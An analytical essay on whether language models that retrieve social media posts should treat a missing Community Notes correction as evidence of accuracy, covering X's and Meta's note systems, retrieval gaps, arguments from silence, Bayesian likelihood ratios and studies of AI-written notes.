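# Should language models treat the absence of crowd correction as evidence of accuracy?

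## Crowd correction on social platforms and what a retrieving model sees

In crowd correction, ordinary users of a social media platform write corrections to misleading posts, other users rate them, and the platform shows the approved ones on the posts. The first large system was Community Notes on X, which began as Birdwatch in January 2021, when X was still Twitter. Meta now runs a system with the same name on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Most posts on these platforms carry no correction. When people ask a language model whether a post is true, the model may fetch the post to answer.

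Columbia Journalism Review described a post on X claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots, for which there is no credible evidence. Someone proposed a correction the same day, and about three hours later it had enough support to appear publicly. An account called Shadow of Ezra then asked the roughly 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to vote the correction down, and after about a day it was no longer shown. Suppose a reader asks a language model whether the claim is true. If the model retrieves the post before the correction appears, it gets only the claim. For most of the next day it may get the correction too, and after that it gets only the claim again, although the evidence has not changed.

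X users often ask Grok, the xAI language model that answers questions on the platform, whether a post is true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) drew a one-in-ten sample, 47,899 queries in all, of replies from January and February 2026 that put phrases such as "is this true" to Grok. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds, so it usually answered long before volunteers could have reached agreement.

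### From proposed note to displayed note

To become a Community Notes contributor, a user needs six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025). Newcomers begin by rating other people's notes, and they can write notes on any post once their ratings have matched the eventual outcome often enough. Other users can request a note, and if enough of them do, X alerts the contributors with the best writing records.

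The note can be at most 280 characters long and includes a link to a source. Its writer must also classify the post as misleading or not misleading. It starts as a proposed note with the status Needs More Ratings, and only contributors can see and rate it. If raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, the status changes to Helpful and X shows the note under the post, which makes it a displayed note. If raters find it unhelpful, the status becomes Not Helpful and the note stays out of public view. A note can also lose its Helpful status. The Kennedy note went from Helpful back to Needs More Ratings, and the post then looked to the public as though nobody had ever objected to it.

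On X, a note that classifies its post as "not misleading" cannot reach Helpful status, however well people rate it. X can therefore show the public that contributors found fault with a post, but a post they checked and found sound looks the same as one they never checked. Wack and Warren counted 2,981 "not misleading" notes on the posts in their study, and X displayed none of them.

Meta's procedure is close to X's. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, a note can be up to 500 characters long and must include a link, and Meta publishes it only if contributors who normally disagree find it helpful. For two weeks after publication, the note can disappear and reappear as new ratings come in. Its status then locks, but the note is still removed if the contributor who wrote it deletes it or leaves the programme.

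X's system has far more notes than Meta's. X's public data release of 1 October 2026 contains 3,133,544 notes and about 235 million ratings, going back to January 2021. About 267,500 of the notes, or one in twelve, have Helpful status. Fewer figures are available for Meta. Mündges reported in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026) that the company announced in September 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes after a year and a half in the United States.

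Mündges takes the 50,000 to be published notes, which would make X's 267,500 the right comparison. There is some doubt about that reading. A year earlier, according to the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, a Meta executive said that 15,000 notes had been written and 900 published. If the new figure counts published notes, Meta's output grew more than fiftyfold in a year. If it counts written notes, the growth was a little over threefold, and far fewer notes are on display than the announcement suggests.

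Meta has also begun tests in sixteen Latin American countries, where people can sign up as contributors but no notes appear in public yet.

Crowd correction on X is no longer entirely human, because X lets AI programs write notes. Mündges cites a finding by the publication Indicator that eight of these programs wrote 50.3% of all the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. The programs cannot rate notes, so people still approve the notes.

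### What reaches the model

A language model without search answers from what it learned in training, which stops at some date. A retrieving model can also write a search query. Software runs the query and adds the returned text to the model's input, alongside the user's question. According to OpenAI's guide to its web search tool, a model can use it to run a search, open a page, and look for something within a page. The developer can choose between live pages and stored copies, and by default the tool limits how much text it returns.

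A person who looks at a post on a phone sees any crowd-written note in a box beneath it. A model receives only what the retrieval software returns, which is the post's text and perhaps the date, the author and some counts of likes and views. Whether the note is included depends on how the software retrieves the post.

One way a model can retrieve posts is through the platform's API, which lets outside software request data. X's *Data Dictionary*, which the company presents as the definitive reference for every field the API returns, has entries for details such as a post's text, author, language and creation time, but none for a displayed note. (The "note_tweet" field holds the full text of posts longer than 280 characters.) However, two pages of X's more technical API specification, *Get Users Me* and *Search Eligible Posts*, show that a post's record can include the identification number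 and match status of a note that X has matched to the post's image or video. The record does not include the note's wording, and it contains no trace of an ordinary note about the post's text.

X has a separate set of API functions for notes, still in a pilot phase, but they are meant for AI programs that write notes. X says these programs can search for posts eligible for a note, submit notes, and retrieve the notes they wrote. X's quickstart guide shows the error message that software gets if it isn't enrolled as a note writer. X also offers AI agents a server that turns more than 200 API functions into tools. An agent that reads posts through this server can easily retrieve a claim without its correction.

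Grok can retrieve posts through xAI's *X Search*, a tool that xAI also sells to outside developers. The model can search posts by keyword or by meaning, look up users, and fetch a single post with its parent posts and replies, which may well contain objections from other users. xAI does not document whether the fetched post includes its note. The developer tool may also differ from whatever supplies posts for Grok's answers on X, so Grok may get every displayed note or none.

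Other agents search X through another model. According to Nous Research's *X (Twitter) Search*, the company's Hermes agent passes its searches to xAI's tool and receives a summary that Grok writes, with citations. A note could reach Grok and still be missing from the summary.

On the open web, the model works from a live page, a stored copy, or a passage cut from one of them. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention notes or labels attached to posts, so here too it is undocumented whether a correction survives. Software that extracts a page's main text, for example, may discard a correction displayed below it. Location can also matter. Meta shows notes only to people its systems place in the United States, so a crawler running on a server in Frankfurt would presumably receive a Facebook post without its note.

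X publishes the data behind Community Notes for anyone to download, and Wack and Warren used it to match notes to the posts in their sample. A developer could build the same lookup into a search tool, though neither xAI nor OpenAI describes doing so.

Models can also get corrections from outside the platform. Full Fact routinely asks the major models about the claims it is checking, before and after it publishes, and found that nearly all of them used its work within hours, sometimes without credit. The charity also complained that the large platforms had disclosed little about how they instruct their models to treat fact checks. So a model may have access to a fact check even when the post it retrieves has no correction attached, but outsiders have little information for predicting how it will use either the fact check or the post.

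### Five situations behind a missing note

Silence here means that a reader or a model sees no note displayed on a post. It can arise in five quite different ways.

1. **The page has no correction system.** This covers most of the web, and also parts of the platforms that do have one. Meta, for instance, does not allow notes on ads, reels or stories.

2. **No one proposed a note.** After setting aside replies and deleted posts, Wack and Warren had 29,294 posts about which somebody had queried Grok. On 84.4% of them, no contributor had written a note of any kind. Replies fare worse still: of the 5,384 they set aside, exactly one had a displayed note.

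3. **Someone proposed a note, but the platform did not display it.** This was the position of 12.3% of the same posts. The hidden note may be a sound objection that is short of ratings, a bad objection that raters threw out, or a defence of the post. Hidden notes do sometimes escape. Columbia Journalism Review reported on one that spread as a screenshot before raters had finished with it, and that note was wrong.

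4. **The platform displayed a note after someone made the copy.** A displayed note was present on 968 of the posts, or 3.3%, when Wack and Warren matched them to X's October release. Only 55 of those posts had one before the first query to Grok.

5. **The platform displayed a note, and retrieval dropped it.** The note was on the post when the software fetched it, and got lost in the API record, the text extraction, the summary or the crawler's location. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

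The percentages cover only two months and only posts that somebody on X had already questioned, so they do not apply to posts in general. They probably also understate how often X displays a note, because Wack and Warren could study only posts that were still online in August 2026. A review of earlier research by Mohammadi and colleagues reports that people delete their posts more often when the posts have notes.

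An outsider can, with some effort, tell several of these histories apart. X's data release includes notes that were never shown to the public, so a researcher can distinguish a post that nobody challenged from one where the challenge failed. Meta lets people browse the notes it has published, but in September 2026 it was still working out how to share more, so outsiders could not make the same distinction on Facebook. When a retrieving model answers a question, its input usually contains a claim and possibly a name and a date, but no note and none of this data.

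When a language model retrieves a post without a displayed note, the question is how much, if at all, it should raise its estimate that the post is accurate.

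## The conditions under which silence is evidence

In an argument from silence, someone concludes that a claim is true, or false, because no one has said otherwise. People reason this way all the time and are often right, though logic textbooks often present it as a fallacy. Someone who has had the radio on for twenty minutes without hearing of a protest in the city centre can reasonably conclude that there isn't one.

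In 2010 the philosopher Sanford Goldberg gave an account of when it works to reason that "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". As Palermos (2015) describes it in *Spreading the Credit*, the believer starts from two premises: she has no memory of anyone reporting the thing, and someone would have reported it to her if it had happened. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the second premise, which Goldberg calls the truth-to-testimony conditional. He gives five conditions that he considers together sufficient for knowledge. Silence may still be some evidence when one of them fails, because a belief can deserve a little more confidence than before without amounting to knowledge.

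### Goldberg's conditions, applied to notes

Silence is evidence only if the believer's community includes a source, a group that tends to report on the matter in question. Community Notes contributors are such a group on X, but most websites have nothing comparable. Goldberg writes as though the source consisted of people who investigate and report. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, require only that a source track the facts and make the evidence available. Their version suits Community Notes, where volunteers and a scoring rule together determine what the public sees.

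The source's coverage must also be reliable, meaning that it uncovers the relevant truths and then publicises them. A newspaper does both, but in Community Notes a contributor can find an error and write a note that the raters never agree to display. Some of the hidden notes that Wack and Warren counted were presumably wrong, but the correct ones contained truths that contributors had uncovered and X did not publicise.

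Enough time must have passed for the source to learn of something and report it. In an Iran Daily interview, *Scholars need brutally honest feedbacks to keep them honest* (2023), Goldberg says he can't expect the New York Times to know about something that happened in Chicago fifteen minutes ago. Contributors also need time to make corrections, and Grok usually answers before they have had enough.

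The silence condition is easy to meet because it requires only that the believer has not come across a report. A retrieving model meets it whenever its input contains no correction, even if X displayed a note and the retrieval software dropped it. The condition fails if the model's search also turns up a Full Fact article on the same claim. The model then has a report to weigh, and the missing note hardly matters.

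Finally, the believer must be able to receive a report if the source issues one. Goldberg's example of someone who can't is a person in a house in Michigan's Upper Peninsula with no internet or newspapers. A model that reads posts through X's standard API is in much the same position. The API leaves out ordinary notes, so the model won't see them however good the contributors are.

### When silence supports a claim

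In Goldberg's usual examples, silence counts against a claim. Goldberg (2022) calls this the "no news shortcut" in a newspaper column, *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*: if he hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't. With notes, people take silence to support a claim, reasoning that a post nobody has rebutted is probably true.

The argument takes Goldberg's form if we treat the post's falsity as the news, so that it becomes "if this post were false, I would have seen a note by now". But this conditional is much less likely to hold than the one about the Eiffel Tower. If the tower collapsed, thousands of people would see it and reporters would compete to tell the story. A false post gets a note only if somebody sees it, doubts it, checks it, finds a source to link to and persuades the raters.

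A missing rebuttal can also count against the claim that nobody rebutted. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, considers a layperson who comes across an objection to established science that no expert has answered. Levy thinks she can dismiss the objection because somebody would have addressed it by now if it were a good one, whereas other philosophers had argued that she can trust the experts only if she sees them respond. To dismiss it, she needs to be justified in believing that experts address objections worth addressing, that they change their minds when an objection is good enough, and that she would hear about it if they did.

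Whether silence counts for or against a claim depends on why its potential critics are quiet. Levy's experts ignore bad objections because they are bad. Contributors may leave a post alone because it is sound, because it is too silly to bother with, or because few of them have seen it.

Levy also restricts his argument to matters of public interest. If a video dates the eruption of Santorini to around 2500 BCE, rather than the accepted range of 1627 to 1600 BCE, a layperson can't dismiss it just because she has heard of no change in expert opinion, since the media probably wouldn't have reported one. A post with the wrong date could likewise go uncorrected for years, so the absence of a note would be very weak evidence that the date was right.

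Goldberg has separately argued that when a hearer stays silent in a conversation, other people are entitled to assume by default that she accepts what the speaker said. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, objects that some of the most serious faults in this view come from its disconnection from the actual world. Even if Goldberg is right, his claim does not entitle anyone to assume that contributors accept a post because it has no notes. A contributor who scrolls past a post is not in a conversation with its author, and most contributors never see the post.

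### Reports that do not reach the believer

The philosopher Axel Gelfert proposed a further requirement, that the evidence must spread beyond the source that first tracked it, which he calls epistemic penetration. Pedersen and Kallestrup illustrate this with news agencies. A national agency may rely on a global one, which relies on its reporters in the field, and the news has to get through the whole chain. They agree that this is necessary, but think their own coverage condition already implies it.

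Whichever view is right about how to classify the requirement, it matters a great deal for models that retrieve posts. Raters can fail to approve a correction, retrieval can miss it, or another model's summary can omit it. In each case, the answering model sees the post without the correction.

A person can also be in an epistemic bubble, an information environment that leaves out relevant sources, without knowing it. Goldberg told Iran Daily that he is in one on the political left and worries that he may not have the coverage he thinks he has. In his column, he describes a progressive friend who was told that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it because he thought he would have heard. Goldberg connects this mistake with what the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla call partisan coverage filtering, in which people's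 preferred news sources report selectively.

The friend's bubble kept the report from him, and not having heard it then gave him a reason to reject it when it arrived by another route. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, treats Goldberg's reasoning as a special case of argument closure, the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton's term for the point at which a discussion may properly end. On her account, appeals to coverage involve very little exchange between the parties and serve to justify dismissing surprising claims. This is efficient when the coverage is good, but inside a bubble it ends the discussion before the missing evidence can be considered.

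Treating a lack of objections as a sign that a post is accurate leads people to accept falsehoods. A false claim that circulates mainly among people who already believe it may meet no objections, and a reader who makes this mistake will become more confident in the claim the more closed the group is.

People who treat silence as evidence find it hard to tell when they are wrong to do so. Levy points out that coverage supports a belief only if the source is reliable, whether or not the believer can tell. Someone who uses the argument from silence to dismiss good objections to bad science may have exactly the same thoughts as someone who uses it to defend good science against bad objections. Palermos puts more weight on the believer, arguing that society supplies the background but that the reliability of such beliefs depends on the person's ability to form the right expectations about it.

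A retrieving model can receive identical text from a post that hundreds of contributors have looked at and from one that nobody could have corrected. To tell the two apart, it needs some information about the platform, the age of the copy and how the text reached it. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests a related skill, whether language models can recognise when a missing item justifies a negative answer.

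### The likelihood ratio of silence

Goldberg's conditions are either met or not, but real coverage comes in degrees. Psychologists who study this kind of reasoning, which they usually call the argument from ignorance, have a Bayesian approach that can handle degrees. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments with nothing wrong in their form. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extend the approach to other supposed fallacies, such as begging the question.

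*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) distinguishes "nobody has said that it exists, so it doesn't" from "nobody has said that it doesn't exist, so it does". The second looks worse, and it is the form of the notorious argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't. The argument that a claim is accurate because no note has corrected it has the same form.

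Their example of a good argument of this form involves a staff picnic. You ask the organiser whether Smith is coming, and she replies that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. If none of the staff have answered her email yet, her reply gives you no evidence either way. If everyone has answered, you can be sure Smith is coming. In between, your confidence should rise with the share of people who have replied.

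Hahn and colleagues also asked 72 students to rate arguments of both forms on a scale from 0 to 10. Arguments of the ghost form averaged 3.36, so the students gave them some weight. In one scenario, about whether a book was on a library shelf, students rated the ghost form higher than the more respectable form, 6.16 to 4.0. These ratings measure what people find convincing, which may not be correct, but they fit the theory's prediction that an argument's strength depends on how complete the source is.

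For notes, the calculation takes only a few lines. Let A mean that a post is accurate and F that it is false, and assume that every post is one or the other. P(A) is the probability of A, and P(A | silence) is the probability of A given that no note is displayed. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is:

P(A | silence) / P(F | silence) = [P(A) / P(F)] × [P(silence | A) / P(silence | F)]

On the left are the odds that the post is accurate once we know that it has no note. The first bracket contains the odds before we knew, and the second contains the likelihood ratio, the factor by which silence multiplies them. Let s, the coverage, be the probability that a false post gets a displayed note. A false post then stays silent with probability 1 − s. Let f, the false-flag rate, be the probability that an accurate post gets a displayed note calling it misleading. An accurate post then stays silent with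 probability 1 − f. Putting these into the second bracket gives:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − f) / (1 − s)

If contributors flag false posts more often than accurate ones, silence raises the odds that a post is accurate. If they flag both equally often, silence doesn't change the odds. If they flag accurate posts more often, silence lowers them.

The ratio also can't exceed 1 / (1 − s), because f is a probability and 1 − f is therefore at most 1. This limit is useful because f may be hard to measure. Anyone who knows the coverage can still calculate how strong the evidence from silence would be if contributors never flagged an accurate post by mistake, and it can't be stronger than that.

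Suppose there are 1,000 accurate posts and 1,000 false ones, and no accurate post receives a note (f = 0). If coverage is 0.9, notes appear on 900 of the false posts, leaving 100 false posts and 1,000 accurate ones without a note. A post without a note is then accurate with probability 1,000 / 1,100, or 91%. If coverage is only 0.05, notes appear on 50 of the false posts, leaving 950 false posts and 1,000 accurate ones without a note. The probability is then 1,000 / 1,950, or 51.3%, which is only slightly above the initial 50%.

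The table shows how the starting probability matters as well. All the values of s are invented, and f is zero throughout.

| Coverage (s) | Likelihood ratio of silence | A claim at 50% moves to | A claim at 10% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 51.3% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 66.7% | 18.2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90.9% | 52.6% |

Silence can double the odds that a claim is true only if the system corrects at least half of false posts. Even if the system corrects nine in ten, the probability that an implausible claim is true rises only from 10% to about 50% when nobody corrects it.

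Pedersen and Kallestrup describe the most favourable case, a domain where, for a high proportion of claims, a person gets evidence for the claim from her source if and only if it is true. They argue that in such a domain, lacking evidence that would justify believing a claim is enough to justify disbelieving it. For notes to meet this condition, s would have to be close to 1 and f close to 0.

The inverse of this ratio appears in work on medical diagnosis. Peot and Shachter (2013), in *Learning From What You Don't Observe*, consider a doctor who asks an open question such as "What is bothering you?" The doctor can infer that a patient who mentions only a rash probably doesn't have a severe headache, because the patient would have mentioned it. Diagnostic software of the time ignored this information and treated unmentioned symptoms as unknown.

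In one worked example, a patient with a rash reports it with probability 0.95, and a patient without one mentions rashes with probability 0.19. The chance of hearing nothing is therefore 0.05 if the patient has a rash and 0.81 if not, so hearing nothing divides the odds of a rash by about sixteen. For a symptom that patients rarely report, the factor approaches 1, and the doctor learns almost nothing from not hearing about it. Contributors are like patients answering an open question, because they choose which posts to write about. They presumably report some kinds of falsehood much more reliably than others, so a single value of s for a whole platform will be too high for some posts and too low for others.

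### Conservation of expected evidence

There is a good argument against telling models to ignore missing notes altogether, even with numbers as small as 51.3%. Nearly everyone agrees that a displayed note should make a model less confident in a post. If so, the absence of a note must make the model more confident, or its probabilities will be inconsistent.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, names the principle behind this and derives it from the basic rules of probability. The probability of a claim before looking at the evidence must equal the average of its probabilities afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

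P(A) = P(A | note) × P(note) + P(A | silence) × P(silence)

The probability that a claim is accurate, P(A), is the average of its probability given a note and its probability given no note, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If both outcomes are possible and the first probability is below P(A), the second must be above it. A model therefore can't plan to lower its estimate when it finds a note and leave it unchanged when it finds none.

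In February 1942, Earl Warren, then the attorney general of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all. Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) uses this example to explain that sabotage is more likely if there is an organised group of saboteurs than if there isn't, so its absence must make such a group less probable. A reader makes the same mistake as Warren by taking a note as proof that a post is false and a missing note as proof that the platform is protecting a lie.

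The principle fixes the direction of the change. How large the change is depends on how often notes appear, as rearranging the equation shows:

rise after silence = fall after a note × P(note) / P(silence)

In the invented case with coverage of 0.05, a note would lower the probability that the claim is true from 50% to zero, a fall of 50 points. Only 2.5% of the posts have notes, so silence raises the probability by 50 × 0.025 / 0.975, or about 1.3 points. With coverage of 0.9, notes appear on 45% of the posts, and the same calculation gives a rise of about 41 points. Yudkowsky writes that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction has to balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. Someone can therefore consistently hold that a displayed note is close to decisive and that a missing one is nearly worthless as evidence.

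The argument also applies only to notes that the model could have seen. Suppose that retrieval preserves a displayed note with probability r, whether the post is accurate or false. The model then sees a note on a false post with probability rs, and the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − rf) / (1 − rs). With coverage of 0.9, no false flags and retrieval that loses half the notes, silence raises the probability that a claim is accurate from 50% to 64.5%, instead of to 91%. If retrieval loses every note, r is zero and the ratio is 1. A model in that position can consistently ignore silence, because it would see no note whether the post was accurate or false.

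A model might also count silence twice. If its starting estimate comes from posts that had no notes, that estimate already includes the effect of silence, and multiplying it by the ratio again would make the model overconfident.

### Informed and uninformed silence

How strongly a missing note counts as evidence also depends on whether the people who stayed quiet knew the subject. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested this with a reference letter for James, who wants to study mathematics. The letter mentioned only that he was punctual and did his best to look smart. When it came from the maths teacher who had taught him throughout his A-level course, students rated him lower than before. When it came from a tutor who met him once a term, it had no reliable effect. The teacher's omission was informative because the teacher would have known whether James was good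 at maths and would have wanted to mention it, while the tutor might not have known.

Contributors who never saw a post would be silent whether or not it was accurate. The more of the silence that comes from them, the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1 and the weaker the evidence that the post is accurate. Silence from contributors who read the post, checked it and found nothing wrong is better evidence, but the post alone doesn't show which group the silence came from.

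Harris and colleagues also distinguish between a source affirming a claim, denying it, and saying nothing about it. X merges affirmation with silence because it never displays notes affirming that a post is accurate. If it did, some accurate posts would carry notes, and silence would be weaker evidence of accuracy for the rest. Hiding these notes therefore makes silence slightly more informative, but it deprives readers of the notes themselves, which are a much better signal.

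Motives also matter, according to Young, Madsen and Yousefi's *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (2023). They asked 325 people to judge a government's tax reforms after a politician had ignored a question about them. Participants took his silence as a sign that the answer he would have liked to give was false. They inferred this more strongly when he was the finance minister rather than a junior member, and when he was in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than on the street. A Bayesian model accounted for 98% of the variation in average judgements across the eight scenarios.

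The inference from silence works because it concerns a single person who knows the answer, wants to give a particular one and is reluctant to lie. The absence of a note doesn't depend on one such person. Thousands of people may never have seen the post, raters may have failed to agree, or some people may have wanted the claim to stand. If the Telegram campaign against the Kennedy note removed it, the note's absence afterward was not evidence that the claim was true.

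## How a proposed note is displayed or withheld

In the Birdwatch pilot, X displayed the notes that collected the most helpful ratings, whoever the raters were. According to research reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues, contributors tended to rate their political allies' notes as helpful and their opponents' notes as unhelpful, so a simple count favoured whichever side had more raters. X replaced this count with a bridging algorithm, which displays a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. The absence of a note therefore depends on the number of raters and the pattern of agreement among them, as well as on whether the post is accurate.

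### The scoring formula

Contributors rate a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and X's software records these as 1, 0.5 and 0. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the formula at the centre of the scoring. It predicts how a particular contributor will rate a particular note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + v_u · v_n

Laprevotte writes f_u and f_n for the last two symbols. The letter v, for viewpoint, avoids confusion with the false-flag rate f. The terms mean the following:

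- μ is the general level of ratings across all contributors and notes.
- i_u is the rater's generosity. It is high for someone who calls most notes helpful and low for someone who is hard to please.
- v_u is the rater's position on a spectrum of opinion, and v_n is the note's position on the same spectrum. Their product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
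- i_n is the note's score. It measures how much more helpful people find the note than the other terms predict.

The software estimates all the terms together, choosing the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings. Contributors who regularly rate the same notes the same way end up close together on the spectrum, so X doesn't need to ask them about their politics. X repeats the calculation every hour for about three million notes and one and a half million raters.

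An invented example shows why support from only one side doesn't help a note. Suppose ten raters on one side call a note Helpful and ten on the other side call it Not Helpful. For all of them, μ and i_u add to 0.5. The raters' positions are +0.5 and −0.5, and the note's position is +1. The product v_u · v_n then adds 0.5 to the prediction for the first ten, making it 1, and subtracts 0.5 for the other ten, making it 0. These predictions match the ratings, so i_n is zero. If all twenty raters call the note Helpful, only a higher i_n can fit the ratings, because any value of v_n that raises the prediction on one side lowers it on the other.

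A note that only one side has rated is harder to judge, because a good note and a partisan one could both get ten Helpful ratings from the same side. X's software favours the partisan explanation. Its calculation includes a penalty that pulls every term towards zero to prevent extreme estimates, and this penalty is five times as heavy on the i terms as on the v terms. Explaining one-sided support by the note's viewpoint therefore incurs a smaller penalty than explaining it by the note's quality. Laprevotte points out that another Helpful rating from someone who shares the note's viewpoint can even lower its score.

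X's core scorer gives a note Helpful status if i_n is at least 0.40 and v_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also have at least five ratings and a minimum surplus of Helpful over Not Helpful ratings, and it must pass other tests, including a check on how many raters marked it as incorrect. X then holds the note for 30 to 60 minutes before showing it to the public. The note can lose its Helpful status until two weeks after its creation.

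These thresholds don't decide every case, because X runs other scorers alongside the core one, including one added in late 2025 that can display notes with fewer ratings. When Laprevotte rebuilt the core scorer, only 59.2% of the notes X had displayed met both main thresholds. The others presumably qualified through another scorer, or his version scored them differently from X's.

The formula also has no term for how careful a rater is. As Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, it gives all raters equal influence after adjusting for ideology. Someone who reads the linked source counts for no more than someone who glances at the note. The paper proposes adding a quality term for each rater, so that X could reach a decision with fewer ratings.

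### Good notes with too few ratings

The penalty on i_n makes it hard for a note with few ratings to pass, however much those raters like it. Take the gap between each rating and what μ, i_u and v_u · v_n predicted for it. This gap is called the residual, and a note's average residual shows how much better than expected it has done so far. With k ratings, the score is:

i_n = average residual × k / (k + 8.97)

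The scoring works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings whose residual was zero, so a note with k actual ratings must have an average residual of at least 0.40(1 + 8.97/k) to reach a score of 0.40.

With ten ratings, the average residual must be at least 0.40 × 1.897, or about 0.76. Since the highest possible rating is 1, ten Helpful ratings are enough only if the formula predicted an average of 0.24 or less from those raters. With fifty ratings, the requirement falls to about 0.47. The table shows an invented note whose average residual stays at 0.6 as ratings come in.

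| Ratings (k) | Average residual needed | Score of a note averaging 0.6 | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.21 | No |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.32 | No |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.41 | Yes |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.51 | Yes |

The note passes at its eighteenth rating, although raters thought just as well of it at the fifth. If the nineteenth rater also calls it Helpful, the note can fall back below the passing score. For example, if this rater is so generous that the formula predicted a rating of 0.8, the residual is only 0.2, which lowers the average, and the score falls from just over 0.40 to 0.39.

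A handful of early ratings may reflect luck or come from a few friends of the writer, so the penalty makes X wait for more. As a result, X also withholds many notes that raters like.

Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes with the status Needs More Ratings that, by his reconstruction, passed all the main tests except the score threshold of 0.40. For 178,783 (33.7%), the average residual was already above 0.40, so they fell short only because they had too few ratings. Most were unlikely to get more. Among those at least 180 days old, 44.3% had received no ratings from established raters after the first day, and 68.8% had none after the third.

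The exact count depends on the reconstruction, which passed 77.8% of the notes that the core scorer had displayed. Some of the 178,783 notes must also have drawn favorable early raters by chance and would have dropped back with more ratings. Even so, many notes are not displayed because people stopped rating them.

Laprevotte proposes comparing each new note with past decisions instead. His rule displays a note if its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes that X has already displayed. On each side of the spectrum, it compares the support, the opposition, the number of ratings, and the number from people far out on that side. The rule also requires a minimum of support and rejects a note if its ratings are no stronger than those of a note that X rated Not Helpful. The new note must also still qualify after one more hostile rating.

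He replayed X's records for 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule displayed 105,019 of them, while X displayed 91,670. The rule recovered 75.4% of X's choices. When both displayed a note, the rule did so faster by a median of 0.9 hours.

X withheld 35,945 notes that Laprevotte's rule displayed, so the posts they were attached to may have looked uncontested to the public. To check the quality of these notes, Laprevotte used ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random, since they are less likely to have strong feelings about the topic. Of their ratings on the added notes, 85.8% were Helpful, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X displayed and 90.8% for everything X displayed. These raters therefore found many of the notes that X withheld about as good as some of those it showed. However, a replay can't show how people would have reacted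 once the notes were public, and the rule would make it easier for a few coordinated accounts to get a note displayed.

### Notes that divide raters

Other notes stay hidden because their support comes mainly from one side, even when they have dozens of ratings, most of them favourable. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, distinguishes these from notes that too few people have rated. Both kinds have the status Needs More Ratings, but X's software marks the divisive ones with an internal flag, FIRM_REJECT.

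Purnell applied this distinction to notes written by AI programs. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 22,499 of these notes had the status Needs More Ratings. Only 7,040 were short of ratings, and X had flagged the other 15,459 (69%). More ratings would not have been enough for the flagged notes unless they came from people on the other side who liked the notes.

It is less clear what the flag shows about the other side. Purnell writes at one point that only people from one end of the spectrum had reviewed these notes, which would leave the other side's opinion unknown. R Street's recommendations, however, describe notes that a majority endorsed and a sizeable minority opposed, which would mean the other side disagreed.

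Laprevotte's replay also gives some reason to doubt that the flag always means a political split. X's core scorer had flagged 12,898 of the 35,945 notes that his rule added, although each had as much support on both sides as at least five notes X had displayed. The 15,459 may therefore include notes that failed for reasons other than a political split.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online disinformation, found in *The trust consensus paradox* that accurate and well-sourced notes about politically charged events frequently went unpublished. This happens because the formula measures whether people from different sides find a note helpful, and they may disagree about a note that is correct.

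Organised raters can also keep a note from display by marking it unhelpful, as Columbia Journalism Review reported of the Kennedy note.

### What AI note writers changed

The 24 AI programs active in the seven months Purnell studied wrote 31,464 notes, which were 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of the displayed ones. X displayed 18.0% of the notes by AI programs and 8.9% of those by people. For notes on politics, the rates were 15.8% and 5.7%.

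The figures on political topics suggest that the wording of a note makes some difference even on divisive subjects. When people rated a note Not Helpful, they cited argumentative or biased language 21.2% of the time for AI notes and 33.3% for human ones. Notes that annoy fewer people on the other side have an advantage under a bridging algorithm.

However, raters were more likely to complain that an AI note wasn't needed. They gave this reason in 50.6% of the Not Helpful ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4% on human notes. For example, one program's note correctly identified the origin of a meme character, but the post was only a joke.

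The comparison of 18.0% with 8.9% makes the programs look somewhat better than they are. All of their notes called the post misleading, whereas 17.6% of the human notes called it "not misleading", and X can't display those. Excluding those notes raises the human rate to about 10.9%. The programs may also have chosen easier posts. Purnell says they mostly don't write about the cryptocurrency spam that many human contributors cover.

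Human contributors wrote roughly as many notes each month as before, so the AI notes added to the queue for human raters. Rating AI notes was a more efficient use of raters' time, with about 304 ratings for each note displayed, compared with 908 for human notes. This is partly because X displayed a larger share of the AI notes, and partly because each one received fewer ratings.

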